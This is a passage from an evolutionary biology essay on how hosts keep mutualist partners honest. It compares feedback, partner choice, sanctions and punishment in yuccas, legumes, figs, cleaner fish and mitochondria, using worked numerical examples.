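Whether a host is punishing its partner or only saving resources depends on what the host itself gains or loses. Suppose a yucca needs 3 more units of resources to bring a flower to fruit, and moth larvae have reduced the value of the seeds it will yield to 2. Keeping the flower would lose the plant 1 unit, so it should drop the flower whatever caused the damage. If the seeds will still be worth 4, keeping the flower gains the plant 1 unit, so a plant that drops it must be punishing the moth, unless the 3 units would bring in more elsewhere.

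That exception matters a lot because, if another flower on the same plant could turn the 3 units into 6 units' worth of seed, the plant gains 2 by dropping the flower that yields 4. So a yucca dropping a flower that would have yielded more than it used doesn't by itself show punishment. Researchers have to compare the flower's yield with that of the best other use of the same resources, which is hard to measure in a plant with hundreds of flowers. *What keeps mutualists honest*, on the science blog Denim and Tweed, explains that biologists who study yuccas had tended to read the dropped flowers as punishment because the plant loses the surviving seeds along with the larvae. Those lost seeds show that the plant gives something up, but not that it loses more than it saves.

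The calculation also suggests that punishment has trouble getting started because the punisher's neighbours share the benefit. Suppose a yucca gives up 1 unit to kill a cheating moth's larvae, and better-behaved moths next year are worth 10 units in total to the 20 yuccas in the area. If the moths spread evenly, each plant gains half a unit. The plant that punished is then half a unit worse off, while its 19 neighbours gain without giving anything up. A client fish that chases its regular cleaner doesn't have this problem, because it gets much of the benefit when the cleaner behaves better.

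Soil nitrogen offers a way to test the same reasoning in legumes. Suppose a nodule uses 3 units of the plant's carbon and returns nitrogen worth 4. If fertiliser then lets the roots take up the same amount of nitrogen for 2, the nodule's nitrogen is worth only 2, and the plant should shut the nodule down even though the bacteria are working as well as before. Weyl and colleagues treat this as a prediction of feedback. A plant that punished cheating would have no reason to do it, but a plant that sanctions in the sense of Kiers and her co-authors, by feeding whatever gives the best return, would also shut the nodule down. The test can therefore show whether a plant is saving carbon or punishing cheating, but not whether saving carbon should be called feedback or sanctions.

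Whatever this response is called, it affects the bacteria. A plant in fertile soil that shuts down good nodules as well as bad ones has a high *f*. If it penalises 80% of cheaters and 60% of cooperators, the penalty in the running example would have to be total just to break even. Fertiliser could therefore weaken selection for good strains without changing the plant's response to poor ones.

In the table, keeping a flower takes 3 units of resources, which have no better use. How the plant treats four flowers shows what kind of host it is.

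| Host | Cheating moth, flower yields 2 | Cheating moth, flower yields 4 | Frost, flower yields 2 | Frost, flower yields 4 | Name in Weyl and colleagues | Name here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds every flower | keep | keep | keep | keep | feedback, if the moth loses at all | feedback, if the moth loses at all |
| Drops what doesn't pay | drop | keep | drop | keep | feedback | sanction |
| Punishes cheaters | drop | drop | drop | keep | sanction | costly punishment |

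The whole quarrel over the name concerns the middle row. One might say that a thrifty plant treats every flower alike, since it applies one rule to all of them, and that the moth's loss is therefore automatic. But the plant gives less to flowers that serve it worse, and for a cheater that makes all the difference. A moth whose flower the plant keeps feeding loses only what the plant's decline costs her, and she shares that with every other moth on the plant. When the plant drops the flower, the loss falls on the moths in it. This is why the four questions set out earlier put the thrifty plant under sanctions. (Some biologists would call the same response feedback within the flower and choice by the plant, which comes from counting partners at two levels.)

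### Damage in general and cheating in particular

In 2011, Archetti and colleagues proposed a different way to distinguish feedback from other mechanisms. They count a host's response to a cheater as feedback if the host responds the same way to any damage of that sort, but not if it responds specifically to cheating. An advantage of this distinction is that researchers can test it without knowing how much a flower is worth.

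The evidence from yuccas favors feedback. Moths damage a flower's ovules, which would become seeds, when they lay eggs among them. Denim and Tweed reports that yuccas also drop flowers when the ovules are damaged but no eggs are laid, citing Marr and Pellmyr (2003). Ant-plants seem similar. In 2006, Edwards and colleagues described one as sanctioning its ants, but plants of this kind also shed branches that have lost many leaves when they have no ants. Ants tend to nest on the youngest shoots, which plant-eating insects prefer, so a colony that doesn't guard its shoot loses its nest because the plant sheds damaged branches anyway.

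These results are good evidence about where the response came from. Jandér and Herre also think that fig sanctions are probably a modification of the way all plants drop unpollinated flowers. All six of their fig species dropped every fig that neither wasp nor pollen had entered. But natural selection can adapt an old trait to a new use. Among related fig species that share this trait, the strength of sanctions ranges from 0.33 to 0.999, so the trait alone doesn't explain the variation. Selection by cheaters might explain it, or the trees might differ for reasons unrelated to wasps.

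Shou's more basic objection is that a plant could have a signal that only cheaters set off, acting through the same pathway as ordinary damage. Artificial damage would still make the plant drop the flower, because it would activate the pathway at a later step. The experiment therefore shows that damage is enough to trigger the response, but not whether cheating has its own trigger. Disabling the pathway wouldn't settle this, because the plant would stop responding to both damage and cheating.

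The criterion also fails in the other direction, because a response specific to cheating needn't be punishment. A yucca that dropped a flower as soon as it detected moth eggs would save more resources than one that waited a few weeks for the larvae to eat the seeds, and would do so purely to its own advantage. The barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa, may be a similar case. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, it holds back rhizobia that fix no nitrogen by repressing the functions that support the symbiosis and switching on its defences. Plants don't respond to poor soil by defending themselves, so this is more than a reaction to shortage. Yet stopping bacteria that take carbon and return nothing clearly benefits the plant and involves no sacrifice.

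The criterion can help in judging the size of *f*, the chance of penalising a cooperator. A yucca that drops any flower with enough damage will sometimes kill the eggs of a cooperative moth because a beetle chewed the same flower. If such accidents raised *f* from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty in the running example would have to remove half of *V* instead of 29%. A response specific to cheating avoids these accidents and so can deter cheating with a milder penalty.

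To test for sanctions in yuccas, a researcher could compare flowers with and without moth eggs that have the same number of damaged ovules and the same amount of pollen. If the plant drops more of the flowers with eggs, it is responding to the eggs. But the two sets aren't equally valuable to the plant, because the eggs will hatch. The researcher would therefore have to kill the eggs after the plant has had time to detect them, then see whether it still drops those flowers even though it would now do better to keep them.

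## Choosing the level at which partners are counted

Wenying Shou argued in 2015 that biologists who disagree about whether a yucca's dropped flowers show partner fidelity feedback or partner choice can both be right, because one is thinking about the flower and the other about the whole plant. Shou redefined both terms to apply at any level, from a single genome to an ant colony. Under these definitions, a case can be classified only when the level is specified.

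### Words that fail to separate feedback from choice

Earlier writers called feedback "automatic" and "passive", and said choice needs "recognition" or a "conditional response". Shou objects that these words are not clearly defined. A biochemist may call a process passive if it uses no ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, while a geneticist may call it passive if it needs no genes. Growth uses both energy and genes, so feedback that works through growth isn't passive in either sense.

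Using "recognition" as the criterion could also misclassify the engineered yeast as partner choice, though it is the clearest experimental case of feedback without choice. The yeast cells can't favour a cooperative neighbour over a cheating one. Still, one could say that they recognise a partner's nutrient through the proteins that carry it into the cell, an argument Shou concedes is somewhat absurd. They also respond conditionally, since they grow beside a cooperator and stop growing beside a cheater.

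Repeated interaction is no safer as a sign of feedback, since a client fish that keeps returning to a good cleaner has chosen it.

Shou had tried other criteria. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, which she co-wrote in 2013, described choice as depending on active mechanisms that a mutation or a drug could disrupt. She began the 2015 paper with a similar rule, which counted dropping a flower as choice if some mutation could prevent it. Her reviewers disliked the rule, and she came to agree with them. A mutation can also stop a yeast cell from taking up lysine, and nobody would call the cell's growth a choice.

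Another suggestion was to count a response as choice only if it evolved to exclude cheaters. Shou rejected this because biologists rarely know why a response evolved, unless they have watched it evolve in the laboratory. She also cited George Price's view that a definition should be physical and leave out preferences and decisions.

### Entities and equal placement

Shou's definitions rest on the entity, a biological structure with a boundary that can be born, grow, survive or die separately from similar structures. It can do so because physical or chemical links join its parts to each other, and no equivalent links join them to its neighbours. A yucca is an entity, and so is each of its flowers, because the plant can drop one flower and keep the next. The larvae inside a flower together form an entity too, since they live or die with the flower. A clump of trees in a forest of similar trees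 is not an entity, because each tree competes with trees outside the clump as well as inside it.

An entity can count as a partner even if it cannot evolve. For example, the flowers on a yucca all have the same genes, and when one falls, the moths' genes are responsible rather than the flower's.

Choice, in the revised sense, requires that one cooperative entity can direct more benefit to cooperators than to spatially equivalent cheaters. Two partners are spatially equivalent if that entity would have interacted with them equally had they been identical, as may be the case when they are the same distance from it or float in the same stirred liquid. A root that feeds whichever fungus is nearest does not exercise choice, even if that fungus happens to be a cooperator.

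A host can choose between partners that are not present at the same time. A host that waits for a cooperator is choosing if it would have favoured that cooperator over a cheater in the same position.

The benefit must also come from one entity, not a population. In the yeast experiment, cooperators and cheaters started at random positions, so both initially had equal access to the lysine-releasing strain as a whole, but that strain ended up supplying mostly cooperators. If we count the strain as a single partner, it seems to have chosen cooperators, although none of its cells could choose.

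Feedback, in the revised sense, requires groups that differ considerably by chance in their share of cooperators and that last long enough for cooperators to benefit from cooperating. Requiring the differences to arise by chance distinguishes feedback from partner choice, which can also make a host's modules differ.

### One yucca, two readings

A hypothetical yucca has ten flowers, each with ten moth larvae. In each of five flowers, nine larvae are the offspring of cooperative moths and one is a cheater's. Each of the other five has one cooperator's larva and nine cheaters' larvae, and the plant drops those five flowers. Of the cooperators' 50 larvae, 45 survive (90%), compared with 5 of the cheaters' 50 (10%).

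This is partner choice at the level of the plant. All 100 larvae live in the same yucca and have the same relationship to it, yet the plant continues to feed far more of the cooperators' offspring.

At the level of the flower, the mechanism is partner fidelity feedback. A flower can't treat its ten larvae differently, so it doesn't choose among them. But the proportion of larvae that are cooperators' offspring varies between flowers, and each larva stays in its flower until the fruit ripens or falls. When cheaters overload a flower, its larvae lose out because their host dies.

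Both descriptions concern the same five falling flowers, which produced the whole gap of 80 percentage points in survival. Attributing 80 points to choice and another 80 to feedback would give an impossible gap of 160, and Shou warns against this kind of double counting. Splitting the credit equally would also be wrong. It implies that a yucca without choice would keep half of its protection, but a mutant that never dropped a flower would lose all of it, because there is only one mechanism.

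She makes the same point with an imaginary yucca that has only one flower. If the plant keeps the flower, cooperative moths do worse than cheating ones, since only the cooperators gave something up. If it drops the flower, both lose their eggs. Cooperators have no advantage in either case, so both readings depend on the plant having separate flowers.

In the bacteria that carry a toxin and its antidote, by contrast, stirring removes partner fidelity feedback but leaves partner choice working, so the two are separate causes and a researcher should count both. In general, a fairly good test for double counting is whether one mechanism can be removed without the other.

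Luke McNally, one of the paper's referees, asked for an experiment that could distinguish partner choice from partner fidelity feedback in figs. Shou replied that choice between a fig tree and its wasp larvae is identical to feedback between the individual figs and those larvae. If so, the dispute over which of these two labels applies is only verbal. Experiments are still needed to find out what makes a tree drop a fig and what the tree gains by dropping it.

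### Mitochondria at four levels

Counting at several levels matters more in practice for mitochondria. Some women carry a mixture of working and defective mitochondrial genomes, and children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. Biologists have traditionally explained the rarity of defective genomes by feedback between whole organisms and their mitochondria, since badly affected people have fewer children. Shou argues that if this were the only check, the children of a mother with both kinds of genome would on average be at least as ill as she is, because defective genomes accumulate in her body and nothing would remove them before she passed them on.

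The table lists the checks she identifies at each level. She contrasts the last row with the others, and the finer predictions follow from the mechanisms.

| Level | Label | What happens | What it predicts for the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes in a mitochondrion | feedback | Mitochondria with mostly working genomes multiply faster | The defective share falls while the egg develops |
| Mitochondria in a cell | choice | The cell takes in, passes on or keeps the working ones | An egg can start with a smaller defective share than the cells around it |
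| Mitochondria in cells that live or die | feedback | Cells with many defective genomes die or stop dividing | The worst eggs disappear, so the average among the rest improves |
| Mitochondria in an organism | feedback | Badly affected individuals leave fewer descendants | No improvement on the mother, on average |

The best examples of choice by cells involve whole mitochondria. A developing fruit-fly egg receives mitochondria from neighbouring nurse cells through a narrow bridge, and only those that function properly gather at the bridge. Some dividing cells pass more of their younger, working mitochondria to one daughter cell. Cells also digest defective mitochondria. In mammalian cells grown in culture, a healthy mitochondrion takes in the protein PINK1 and breaks it down, but on a damaged one PINK1 stays on the surface and triggers digestion.

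Feedback between cells and mitochondria depends on how few mitochondrial genomes reach each egg. According to figures that Shou cites, a mature mouse egg contains about 100,000 of these genomes. Early divisions reduce this to about 4,000 per cell, and the cells that will form the new mouse's eggs or sperm have a median of about 200, with some having as few as 30.

Suppose that 30% of a mother's mitochondrial genomes are defective, and treat the bottleneck as a single random draw, which is a big simplification. If each egg cell draws 200 genomes, about two thirds of the eggs end up with between 27% and 33% defective. If each draws 30, about two thirds end up with between 22% and 38%. If eggs with more than 40% defective genomes then die, a draw of 200 loses roughly one egg in a thousand, and the average stays at 30%. A draw of 30 loses about 8% of eggs, and the average among the survivors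 falls to 28.5%.

The percentages are invented, but they show that egg death can't have much effect without a tight bottleneck, and that one round of it may not have much effect even with one. A tight bottleneck also makes siblings differ more, so the mother's average predicts any one child's value poorly.

Grouping also matters for mitochondrial genomes, because mitochondria keep fusing and splitting. A model that Shou describes predicts that frequent fusion spreads the genomes evenly, so that defective ones benefit from the work of the others and can become common. Too little fusion or splitting also harms cooperative genomes, because mutation eventually produces a cheater in each isolated mitochondrion and the cheater takes over.

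The evidence that healthy mitochondria grow faster and are selectively transported comes from fruit flies. The idea that mass egg death in birds and mammals removes defective genomes is still a hypothesis, though species with few offspring do tend to have tighter bottlenecks and lose a larger fraction of their eggs, which supports it. The filtering does not seem to be general, because some defective genomes in yeast and female mammals reach the next generation without any bias, depending on the mutation. A prognosis would therefore have to consider which filter, if any, acts on the particular mutation.

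Double counting is a risk here too. Defective mitochondria in developing eggs may multiply more slowly because their own genomes are defective, or because the cell digests some of them. If digestion explains the slower growth, the top two rows of the table describe one mechanism. Shou leaves open which explanation is correct.

### Where the experimental tests fail

The earlier test for feedback, which compares an undisturbed community with a stirred one, isolates choice only if partners can still choose in the stirred community. Shou imagines a yeast cell that finds cooperative partners by moving towards higher concentrations of adenine, which stirring would prevent. The solution, as described earlier, is to use a mutant that cannot choose.

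Even undisturbed, this cell could choose a clump of cells that released plenty of adenine, but it couldn't tell the cooperators in the clump from the cheaters.

A mutant that disables choice doesn't separate the two mechanisms in yuccas, because stopping the plant from dropping flowers also removes the feedback between flowers and larvae. One would expect this if there were only one mechanism. But in a new system, failing to separate the two could mean either that they are identical or that the researcher hasn't found the right mutant.

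Predicting the outcome from separate measurements, as Shou recommends, is also demanding, even for bacteria, and hardly anyone could do the equivalent for a yucca. For the toxin-carrying bacteria, the measurements she lists are each type's birth and death rates when grown alone at low and high density, the amount of toxin a bursting cell releases, and the harm done by different toxin concentrations. On a surface, the researcher would also need to know how the toxin spreads.

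### What the referees pressed her on

In the reviews published with Shou's paper, Bull suspected that much of the confusion in the field came from ignoring levels within an individual. But he found Shou's use of "entity" cryptic and wanted the formal definition to include the explanation, so that later writers would quote the explanation too.

He also asked for a definition of feedback, even if it said only that feedback is everything except choice. When the revised paper did roughly that, he objected that the category could then include undiscovered mechanisms. Shou rewrote the definition in terms of lasting groups that differ by chance.

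*Pleiotropic mutations can rapidly evolve to directly benefit self and cooperative partner* (Hart, Chen and Shou, 2021), a later paper from her laboratory, shows why the change mattered. It describes two yeast strains that fed each other in well-mixed liquid. Cells of one strain repeatedly acquired mutations in the gene *ECM21* that made them grow faster when lysine was scarce and, for each unit of lysine they used, release more of the nutrient their partner needed. Similar mutations arose when the strain grew without its partner. The mutations help the partner without discrimination or lasting groups, so under the remainder definition they would have counted as feedback, even though stirring had removed feedback from the culture.

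McNally wondered whether the distinction was only semantic, but thought it probably was not. He suggested that its real strength lay in separating demography (who lives with whom and how groups grow) from plasticity (changes in an individual's behaviour). Shou answered that plasticity occurs in feedback too, since a cooperator grows slowly beside a cheater and fast beside another cooperator. McNally's proposal thus has the same weakness as "conditional response".

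Both referees wanted a version of the Price equation with separate terms for choice and feedback. Shou couldn't find a meaningful one, because choice can affect both existing terms. Sticky yeast cells clump with other sticky cells, which makes groups differ more from one another and raises the covariance. The toxin-carrying bacteria kill non-carriers in their own group, which changes the within-group term. Group lifespan also affects both terms. Cooperators get little back from short-lived groups, and in very long-lived groups cheaters increase until the groups look alike.

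### The cost of a label that depends on the level

Under Shou's scheme, the label for a mechanism depends on the level at which partners are counted, but the definition of an entity does not settle which level to use. Whenever a host cuts off whole modules, a biologist can call the response choice by counting at the level of the host, or feedback by counting at the level of the module. Philosophy offers no agreed level either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the status of the various units as still very actively disputed.

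A classification can also depend too much on where the boundary of an entity is drawn. The root patches in Bull's hypothetical plant behave very much like the yeast, growing beside cooperators and failing beside cheaters. Shou accepts choice by the plant but not by the yeast population, and the only obvious difference is that the patches belong to one body. This difference doesn't affect the bacteria, but it may affect how the response evolves. The rest of the plant can use carbon that a dead patch no longer takes, whereas a starving yeast cell isn't part of a larger body that could benefit. However, Shou's definition of choice doesn't mention this benefit.

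Tit-for-tat is also hard to classify. In her replies to the referees, though not in the published paper, Shou noted that proportional tit-for-tat, which she classes as feedback, becomes ordinary tit-for-tat when there are only two players, and she counted that as feedback too. Yet her definition of choice also fits ordinary tit-for-tat, since a player who meets a cooperator and a cheater in separate games soon gives more to the cooperator. The classification therefore depends on whether a biologist counts the pair or the player, and either can be counted. Most people would describe copying a partner's last move as a response to that partner, and calling it feedback hides the response.

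These problems may help explain why few others have adopted the scheme. eLife, the journal that published it, lists 14 citations. Hart and colleagues define partner choice as preferring cooperators to "spatially equivalent" cheaters, but introduce the two mechanisms without mentioning levels. Open rejection seems just as rare. The plant and fungus model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, published ten years after Shou's paper, uses the 2004 definition of feedback. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* gives feedback its own term in its fitness equations, separate from the host's control over its symbionts.

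Some recent work divides the subject differently. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, a review of how mitochondria became established, separates feedback within a generation from feedback that reaches the partners' offspring. *Mutualists construct the ecological conditions that trigger the transition from parasitism* (2022) is closer to Shou in its hypothesis that spatial structure can create higher levels of selection that favour mutualism, but it is about how mutualisms begin.

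Users of the scheme can reduce this drawback by naming the level at which they count partners and counting each mechanism once. Others can check a claim of "choice by the plant among its nodules", but not "legumes use partner choice", which omits the level. The level should also suit the question. A biologist who wants to know whether cheating moths will spread should count at the flower, because the larvae in each flower are mostly of one kind, which protects cooperators. A biologist who wants to know why yuccas drop flowers at all should count at the plant, because the plant gains or loses depending on how it uses the resources it saves.

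## Whether sanctions are a form of partner choice

Biologists who agree that a soybean is the host and its nodules are the partners, and that the plant cuts supplies to a poor nodule, can still disagree about whether this counts as partner choice. Sachs and colleagues would say it does, while Denison would call it a sanction. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, come close to holding both views. In one sentence on the mechanisms that control cheating, they describe sanctions as "passive partner choice" but list them separately from "active partner switching" and punishment.

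### How nearly the two conditions agree

A host that refuses a bad strain and a host that starves it later both need information about their partners' quality and a rule for acting on it, and both end up giving more to good partners than to bad ones. The illustrative conditions given earlier for choice and for sanctions show how similar the two are.

In both, a partner gains *V* from the exchange and pays *c* to provide its service. If a refused partner gets nothing, choice favours cooperation when

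*V*(*d* − *e*) > *c*(1 − *e*),

where the host refuses cheaters with probability *d* and cooperators, by mistake, with probability *e*. If a penalty takes away everything the partner would have gained, sanctions favour cooperation when

*V*(*p* − *f*) > *c*,

where *p* and *f* are the chances of penalising a cheater and a cooperator. With *V* at 5, *c* at 1 and mistakes at 0.1, a host has to refuse more than 28% of cheaters or penalise more than 30% of them. The small gap comes entirely from cooperators that the host rejects by mistake. One that the host refuses at the start has not yet spent anything on its service, while one that the host penalises later has already paid. For a partner that pays in advance, as a yucca moth does when she gathers pollen, the gap disappears.

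The same scheme covers a partner with an outside option. A refused partner that gets *u* elsewhere loses *V* − *u*, so refusal is a penalty that removes the fraction 1 − *u*/*V* of its gain. If *V* is 5 and *u* is 3, the partner loses 40% of *V*. The table compares refusal with a later penalty of the same size.

| Chance of a mistake (*e* or *f*) | Outside option (*u*) | Cheaters the host must refuse at the start | Cheaters the host must penalise later |
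|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 65% | 80% |

The gap equals *ec*/(*V* − *u*), so it is substantial only for an error-prone host whose rejected partners do well elsewhere. The best argument for a single label is that in all other cases the two mechanisms put almost the same selection pressure on a symbiont, so one equation could model whether cheaters spread under either.

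### Signals and performance

The equations take the host's accuracy as given, but its accuracy in admitting partners depends on different things from its accuracy in sanctioning them later. Suppose a legume uses a chemical signal at the root to refuse 80% of poor strains but only 10% of good ones. A good strain then acquires a mutation that stops it fixing nitrogen but leaves its signal unchanged. The plant refuses the mutant 10% of the time, the same rate as for its cooperative ancestor, so *d* − *e* is zero and no value of *V* favours cooperation. Inside a nodule, however, the mutant delivers no nitrogen, so the plant can penalise it as often as any other poor strain.

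*Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* reports that a non-fixing mutant and its almost identical ancestor often form the same number of nodules when they compete, but that hosts can often favour the better strains among naturally occurring ones. The wild strains may signal their quality honestly. Alternatively, the genes for signalling may lie close to the genes for fixing nitrogen, as many of them do in *Mesorhizobium*, a genus of rhizobia, so that bacteria tend to inherit matching versions of both. In that case, the signal is useful to the plant only until a mutation breaks the match.

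It is hard to design an experiment that tests for both choice and sanctions. The argon treatment that Kiers and colleagues used on soybeans is a good test for sanctions because all the nodules contain the same strain, but for the same reason it could not have detected choice in the narrow sense. Using different wild strains makes choice possible, but the strains also differ in how well they compete with each other, and the results of that competition can look like choice by the plant. Most studies find evidence of either choice or sanctions, and which one they find may often depend on the design.

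Judging symbionts by performance also has a weakness, because the host judges all the symbionts in a module together. A pollen-free fig wasp that enters a fig alongside a pollinator can therefore escape sanctions without giving a false signal.

Whether a host acts before or after an exchange is only a rough guide to the kind of information it uses. The client fish that watched cleaners through one-way mirrors judged their performance before exchanging anything with them, and a yucca that dropped a flower on detecting moth eggs would be using a sign of future damage after the moth had laid them. Classifying cases by timing is easy and works well enough for most of them, but a researcher who wants to know how a cheater could get past a host will learn more by asking what the host responds to.

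Partner choice and sanctions also differ in what they require, though less than it first appears. Choice usually requires alternative partners, while sanctions require control of a resource. A client with one cleaner in reach cannot pick another, and a flower cannot take back nectar that a bee has already drunk. But a plant that cuts off a nodule benefits only if it has a better use for the carbon, so it needs an alternative too, even if that is just growing more root. And an organism can benefit from refusing a partner that would do more harm than good, even if it has no replacement.

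### Leaving and chasing

Client fish have a third response to cheating, the costly punishment described earlier, and it is the hardest to classify as partner choice. Bshary and Bronstein, in *A General Scheme to Predict Partner Control Mechanisms in Pairwise Cooperative Interactions*, take their definition of punishment from a 1995 paper by Clutton-Brock and Parker. They suggest that a sanction could be called "pseudo-punishment" because it harms the partner only as a by-product. In partner switching, an individual that has received poor service goes to someone else for its next exchange.

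On the reef, choosy clients tend to flee from a cleaner that bites them and go elsewhere next time, while residents, which have only one station in reach, tend to chase the cleaner. In 2005, Bshary and Grutter tested whether fleeing and chasing make cleaners bite less. They caught 24 cleaner wrasse around Lizard Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, and offered them plates with seven bits of prawn and seven of fish flake. As in their experiment on watched cleaners, eating the prawn stood for biting a client. Before any training, prawn made up 91% of the first seven items the cleaners ate.

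The researchers then split the fish into three groups of eight. For the control group, the plate did not react to what the cleaner ate. For the "client flees" group, the researchers pulled the plate away for a minute when the cleaner ate prawn, and ended the trial when it ate prawn again. For the "client chases" group, they used a lever to chase the cleaner around the tank with the plate for a second or two, and after the second bite of prawn they chased it again and took the plate away. After six training trials, every cleaner got a plate that did not react to anything. The control fish now ate more prawn, up from 92% to 100%, while the fish in both of the other groups ate significantly less prawn than at the start.

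The groups were small, but the control fish changed in the opposite direction from the others, so the result is hard to explain by the cleaners tiring of prawn. It is less clear what the cleaners learned from, because the chasing plate also left after the second bite and they may have learned partly from losing their food. The fleeing plate had no other cleaner to visit and came back a minute later, so the experiment tested leaving rather than switching partners. This hardly matters to the cleaner, which loses the same food wherever the client goes next, but whether leaving is worthwhile for the client depends on what other cleaners it can visit.

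Punishment differs most from partner choice and sanctions in what determines whether the client benefits. Suppose a visit is worth 5 to a client if the cleaner doesn't bite and 3 if it does, and that the client loses 1 by chasing the cleaner, which stops it from biting on the client's next visit only. Chasing then gains the client 2 if it returns to the same cleaner and nothing if it doesn't, so the client benefits overall when the chance of returning is above one half. A resident fish with one station easily passes this threshold. A fish that divides its visits equally among four stations does not, and does better to leave without chasing. The chance of returning has no bearing on whether a soybean benefits from moving carbon to a better nodule.

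A resident client has only one cleaner available, so when it chases that cleaner and then stays with it, it punishes the cleaner without choosing a partner. The 2004 definition still counts this as partner choice. That seems a good reason to define "choice" more narrowly, even for someone who is happy to include sanctions.

A client's departure is harder to label. A client that swims off during an inspection deprives the cleaner of the rest of its meal, which is a sanction as the term is used here. If the client then goes to a different station, it has also made a choice before its next exchange. Jandér and colleagues treat a client's departure from a pair of cleaners as equivalent to a sanction on a whole module. Bshary and Bronstein describe the ability to end an interaction early and the option of switching partners as different mechanisms, and the same fish can use both within a few seconds.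 Researchers can label the departure and the next visit separately, as long as they count the cleaner's loss of its next meal from that client only once.

### A plant that uses both

Using one label for partner choice and sanctions would obscure whether a host does both, and whether it favours the same partners each time. In the 2023 study of wild strains cited above, Angeliqua Montoya and her co-authors describe two possibilities. If a host chooses its partners well, it has little need to sanction them, and natural selection might let one of the two abilities decay. Alternatively, if neither ability is very accurate, selection could maintain both, so that they work like a series of sieves.

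Montoya and colleagues worked with *Acmispon wrangelianus*, a wild annual legume, and eight *Mesorhizobium* strains from its nodules, which ranged from useless to very beneficial. They made red and green fluorescent versions of each strain and gave plants either one strain or two, in all 28 possible pairs. They swapped the colours in a second set of plants in case the markers themselves had an effect. The experiment had eight repetitions and used 592 plants, including some that got no bacteria. The researchers counted the nodules each strain formed to measure its success at entering the plant. In two of the repetitions, they also counted the living cells inside nodules to measure how each strain fared there.

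Strains that helped the plant more left more living cells and took a larger share of the nodules when two strains competed. They also formed more nodules when the plant had only one strain available. Larger plants make more nodules, which would be feedback rather than choice, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for plant size. The strains' growth rates without a plant did not explain it either.

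A strain's success in getting in depended partly on its rival. Its own genes accounted for about 32% of the variation in how many nodules it formed, the rival's genes for 14%, and the particular combination of the two for 7%. So the outcome has both an absolute and a relative component, in the terms introduced earlier for choosers' rules. (The share of nodules is less useful for this purpose, because one strain's share has to fall when the other's rises.)

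Plants also seemed to benefit from admitting fewer poor strains. The researchers compared the growth of plants given two strains with the average growth of plants given each strain alone. Plants given both strains exceeded this average by more when the better strain held more of the nodules. Two of the eight strains were useless and formed few or no nodules beside a better one. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs containing these strains may account for much of the result.

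The experiment is good evidence that one species' symbionts can be filtered at both stages, with the same strains favoured each time, but weaker evidence that the plant does the filtering. Bacteria that enter roots more easily because they are better competitors would produce the same pattern, and Montoya and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet separate this from control by the host. Each comparison between benefit and success also rests on only eight strains and one plant genotype. The two stages may also overlap in the data, because the researchers counted nodules at harvest. Some nodules may have formed after the first ones had started to supply nitrogen, so the count could include some response to that service.

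Two filters together can make cooperation pay even when neither would do so alone. Suppose again that *V* is 5 and *c* is 1, and that a host refuses 20% of cheaters and 10% of cooperators. Refusal alone is not enough, because the host would have to refuse more than 28% of cheaters. Suppose the host also penalises half of the cheaters and 10% of the cooperators it admits, and each penalty removes 40% of *V*. These penalties alone would not be enough either, because each would have to remove more than half of *V*. With both filters, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × (5 − 1 − 0.2), or 3.42, and a cheater 0.8 × (5 − 1), or 3.2. Cooperation therefore pays, at least if getting past the first filter does not change a symbiont's chance of a penalty.

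A biologist who tested only this host's choice, or only its sanctions, would conclude that the mechanism was too weak to stabilise the mutualism and might look for another explanation.

### Describing the game instead of naming the mechanism

One way out of the argument is to stop asking which label fits and describe the situation that the partners are in. Bshary and Bronstein do this with five questions about an interaction between two individuals, and each answer narrows down the mechanisms that could keep partners cooperative:

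1. Does either partner invest, meaning that it gives up some immediate payoff to benefit the other?
2. Would a partner gain by cheating one that cooperates?
3. Are the stakes similar for both, or could one partner kill the other?
4. Do they meet once or repeatedly?
5. Can either of them go to someone else?

Not every case needs all five questions. If neither partner gives anything up, there is no cheating to prevent, so the remaining questions don't matter. The table shows how some of their examples are classified.

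| Interaction | What decides the case | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Two jackals hunting together | Neither gains by holding back | None needed |
| Cleaner and predatory client | The client could eat the cleaner, but gains more from repeated cleaning | The threat of being eaten |
| Cleaner and visiting client | Only the cleaner can cheat, they may meet again, and the client can go elsewhere | Partner switching |
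| Cleaner and resident client | As above, but the client can't go elsewhere | Punishment |
| Yucca and moth | The moth acts first, and the plant can then accept or reject the result | Sanction |
| Hamlet fish trading eggs | Both would gain by cheating, and they can split a single meeting into parts | Offering eggs in small parcels |

The two rows for clients that don't eat cleaners differ only in the answer to the last question, so the scheme explains why clients in the same mutualism leave in one case and chase the cleaner in the other. It also makes the predictions easy to check. Bshary and Bronstein say they know of no real example for some of the combinations. For instance, they predict punishment when two partners with similar stakes both invest, only one is tempted to cheat, and they meet repeatedly without being able to switch.

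The scheme also suggests why the dispute over merging has been so hard to settle. In the five questions, "partner choice" describes the situation, specifically whether an individual has access to other partners. "Sanction" comes from a separate table in the same paper, which sorts responses by whether the responder gives anything up and whether they work by reward or by loss. The two terms therefore describe different things, and a response can involve either, both or neither. But Bshary and Bronstein describe the yucca's sanction as the option to reject a bad offer, which is very close to what most people would call a choice.

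To keep the main scheme manageable, they leave out a sixth question, whether others are watching. Being watched can make cleaners behave better, as described earlier. In the scheme's terms, a bystander that avoids a biting cleaner acts purely in its own interest, as a plant does when it imposes a sanction.

The scheme's main limitation for the plant mutualisms is that it covers only two players. A soybean with fifty nodules, or a fig with two wasps in it, has to be treated as a set of separate pairs, so the scheme can't represent a cheater that escapes because it shares a module. Its questions are also harder to answer than they look. The fourth question is difficult to apply to legumes for the same reason as the 1991 definitions, but this matters less here because ending a single interaction early and imposing a sanction fall in the same row of the paper's table. Finally, several mechanisms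 can fit the same game, and Bshary and Bronstein present it as a task for theorists to work out when one mechanism beats another.

### When one label is enough

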